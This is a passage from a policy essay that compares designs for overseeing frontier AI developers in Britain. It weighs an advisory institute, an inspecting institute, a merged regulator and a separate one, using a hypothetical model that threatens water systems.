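The company loses 31 by telling the merged body, so it will do so only if the chance of detection times the penalty for concealment exceeds 26. If the chance of detection is one in two, the penalty must be above 52. Under the separate design, if there is a one-in-ten chance that the news reaches the regulator, the company's expected loss from telling the institute is 4, which makes telling just worthwhile. The company keeps quiet once that chance rises above about 13%. But an institute that knew attackers could soon interfere with the water supply would surely tell someone.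 Ritchie's limits would need an exception for emergencies, and the company would know this.

The company talks to the institute most freely in the two designs without a regulator, because it risks only leaks and nobody can make it delay the release. The lack of power to force a delay matters less with a responsible company, which would probably delay anyway once it had expert advice. A reckless company might tell nobody under any of the designs, and if the news got out, only the merged body or the separate regulator could stop the company.

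An inspecting institute would do better than an advisory one against a company that kept quiet. It could demand the model and the company's test results, and a court could fine the company for hiding them. If the institute's standard tests covered water systems, it would probably find the problem without help. It still could not stop the release, so a government that chose this design would need to give ministers or another regulator some emergency power.

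The ten working days that EU law normally gives a company to reply would use up the two weeks available. A British regulator with similar rules would need the power to impose temporary measures before hearing from the company. An advisory institute avoids such procedures but has no right to see the model in time, as the White House's intervention in September showed.

The October clause might not help either. If it applies to developers because essential services use their models, as Smith suggests, it might not cover an unreleased model that no British essential service is using.

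### Why some would keep it voluntary

British opponents of an AI regulator often argue that the country already has enough regulators. "I do not support having a single AI regulator," Lord Harper, a Conservative, told a Lords committee in June, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and weigh those principles against their duties to support growth and innovation. Ritchie quotes Baroness Lloyd of Effra on the government's policy, who likewise described AI as "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors".

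This makes sense for many uses of AI. The drinking water regulator knows far more about pumps and treatment works than an AI specialist, so it is better placed to decide what a water company may let a model control. But in the two-week example nobody is using the model yet, and the water company can't repair the model's safeguards. Ritchie points out that the government could ask a few developers to make their models resistant to jailbreaks, or it could ask thousands of their customers, who lack the expertise and the means to do so. The Joint Committee on Human Rights adds that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the companies that deploy their models.

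A better argument for the voluntary system is that an adviser can have a lot of influence without any powers. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. The next day he read parts of the letter to MPs and published it. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for international agreement on four principles, including independent checks on how developers manage risk. He told MPs that the experts doing these checks might be embedded in the companies.

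If a regulator had sent such a letter, people might have suspected it of wanting a bigger budget or more powers. An advisory institute is less open to that suspicion, though not immune to it. But the letter influenced ministers and not companies. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but they can refuse both.

Some of the companies' leaders seem less attached to voluntary arrangements than Harper is. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the new principles, given that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, Burnham said he had heard from people in the industry that intervention was needed. Ritchie quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark as saying that when one company's change to its own rules matters so much, it is "a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing". These remarks are some evidence that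 companies wouldn't stop cooperating merely because Parliament had passed a law. But a company that sincerely wants its industry regulated may still be careful about what it tells the regulator.

The first hearing of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry, on 13 October, showed another way to get candid information. The committee reported that former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described leaving over safety concerns, and that it then put their evidence to representatives of four companies. MPs therefore did not have to rely on the companies to criticise themselves. The committee later listed weak whistleblower protection as one of its ten gaps, which Parliament could close under any of the four designs.

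### One strong team or two weaker ones

The British institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan. A separate regulator would need some of its own, if only to judge whether a company's answers made sense. If it hired 30 from the institute, the institute would lose nearly a third of its specialists. The EU AI Office would have the same problem if it built a firewall.

In a merged body, the specialist who found a flaw in a model's safeguards could help write the rule against it and then check whether the company had fixed it. Two separate bodies would need to explain technical findings to each other, and a company might exploit any disagreement between them.

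The duplication may be smaller than it looks, though. A regulator also needs lawyers, investigators and people who draft guidance, and most of the institute's researchers would be poorly suited to those jobs. The regulator could also pay the institute to run its standard tests. Since the law would require companies to submit to those tests, the institute would not breach any confidence by sharing the results.

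The same testers might run compulsory tests and also hear in confidence about a company's unexplained results. Rules can keep the files separate, but the testers will still remember what the company told them when they next advise the regulator. Assigning different testers to each job would reduce this risk but split the team again. The choice between one team and two is therefore partly between expertise and confidentiality, and it gets easier as the institute grows. The November Budget allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much the institute would get.

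Making the institute a regulator could help or hurt its recruitment of AI researchers, and nobody seems to have asked them about it. Many would probably rather test an unreleased model than prepare evidence for a tribunal, and might leave a body that spent its time on enforcement. Others might join because their findings would have consequences.

Conflict-of-interest rules would be a more predictable difficulty. The European Commission has to be wary of outside experts who have recently worked for developers. If a British regulator were as wary about its own staff, it would have trouble hiring from the companies, where many people with the right experience work. An advisory institute can be less strict because its staff do not decide whether a former employer can release a product.

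### Capture and political pressure

Staff also move in the other direction. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan that this was "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

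She did not accuse Clifford of misusing anything, and ARIA is not the institute. But the institute's staff could also move to the companies they test, and may not want to offend a future employer. Enforcement powers would increase the temptation to be lenient, because companies would gain more from a lenient enforcement decision than from a lenient report.

Another reason for an advisory institute to be lenient is that it depends on companies for access. Ritchie remarks that even its evaluation of Mythos emphasised the model's increased capabilities as much as its risks. The merged body and the inspecting institute would both have a legal right of access, so they would depend less on companies' goodwill.

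The merged body would have a different conflict of interest. Once it had licensed a model, its testers would have a reason not to find serious faults, because these would show that their colleagues had made a mistake. Congress separated accident investigators from the US Department of Transportation for much the same reason. A separate institute could criticise the regulator as well as the company.

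Whoever could stop a release would probably face the most political pressure. A British body that delayed an American model could expect tariff threats like the one President Trump made against the EU. Under the separate design, the regulator would take most of the pressure and the institute could keep publishing test results. Having no powers would not protect the institute completely, as it found in September.

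Burnham also wants to use the institute abroad. He has offered its expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Foreign governments may be more willing to accept help from a tester than from a regulator that might one day restrict their own companies' products. Merging the two roles could therefore weaken Britain's influence, though the EU AI Office has enforcement powers and still works with foreign institutes.

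It also matters who decides how much risk is acceptable. ControlAI would have an appointed board set the thresholds, while the business committee thinks elected politicians should decide. Ministers are easier to hold to account, but they may be tempted to approve a popular product or punish an unfriendly company. The American commerce secretary's use of export controls in June shows how abruptly a politician can act when no specialised procedure exists. Ritchie cites a poll in which 89% of the British public wanted a new independent AI regulator. This suggests voters would not want ministers to make every decision, but it does little to help choose between a merged body and a separate one.

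### British powers over American companies

Whichever body held the powers would mostly be regulating foreign companies. The business committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Britain can still set conditions for products sold to British customers, as it does for foreign cars, and can fine a company's British business.

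Smith thinks Britain is too dependent on foreign models to risk this. In October someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs on 70% of websites. British defenders need such tools as soon as attackers have them. Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

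These figures are weaker evidence against a regulator than they first seem. Britain had no regulator for general-purpose models, so something else must explain its 7%, perhaps data-protection law or the order in which companies launch products. The EU has much more law on AI, and its figure was four percentage points higher. A short delay to a few releases may be acceptable, but it would do much more harm if the delayed model was the best available tool for finding security flaws.

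Whether British powers would work depends on the harm. Ritchie gives the example of a model that can easily be drawn into sexual conversations with children. Britain could keep that model off its market, and British children would be little affected if the United States allowed it. But if an American model helped someone start a pandemic, the virus would reach Britain even if Britain had banned the model.

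The water example is more like the pandemic. A British order could stop the company from selling its model in Britain, but an attacker abroad could still use the American version against a British water company. The water company's engineers would not have the model to help them find the flaws first. For dangers that cross borders, an early warning could be more useful than the power to ban the model. With two weeks' notice, water companies could disconnect vulnerable equipment or install extra monitoring. This favours whichever design gets the warning soonest. A law that made AI companies less willing to share information could leave Britain less safe even if they obeyed every order.

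Ritchie would answer that British rules can be useful even though they stop at the border. A developer that has to fix a dangerous model for one large market may prefer to fix it everywhere rather than maintain two versions. Unilateral rules would also give Britain something to trade in international negotiations. The EU can threaten such rules more credibly than Britain can, since its market is several times larger, but British and European regulators could make the same demands.

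Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither candour nor enforcement helps much. The institute can download and test the model without permission, and no regulator can recall the copies. A British power over release would have to apply before publication, but many developers of open-weight models are in China, and few of them are likely to consult British officials first.

### Combining the designs

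Parliament could give the institute a right to see models and test results, and create a separate regulator to decide what companies must do about them. The regulator would receive the results of standard tests and any warnings of imminent danger. The institute would not share anything else that companies volunteered. A court could fine a company that withheld something the institute had asked for, without the institute having to judge whether the company's model was safe enough to sell.

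With this combination, inspections can uncover what companies don't volunteer, and a separate regulator can stop a release, but it also has the complications of both arrangements. Companies would need to know which staff they were talking to and in what role. The exception for emergencies would have to be narrow enough that engineers could report an odd result without expecting the regulator to contact them.

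Parliament could do this in stages, starting with a right of access, which is easier to legislate because officials can define what they are asking for. Companies would realise that a regulator might follow, and the most cautious would treat the institute as one already. Delay would also be risky, because if the two-week example happened under the law as it stood at the end of November 2026, Britain's protection would depend on the company choosing to tell the institute and then choosing to wait.
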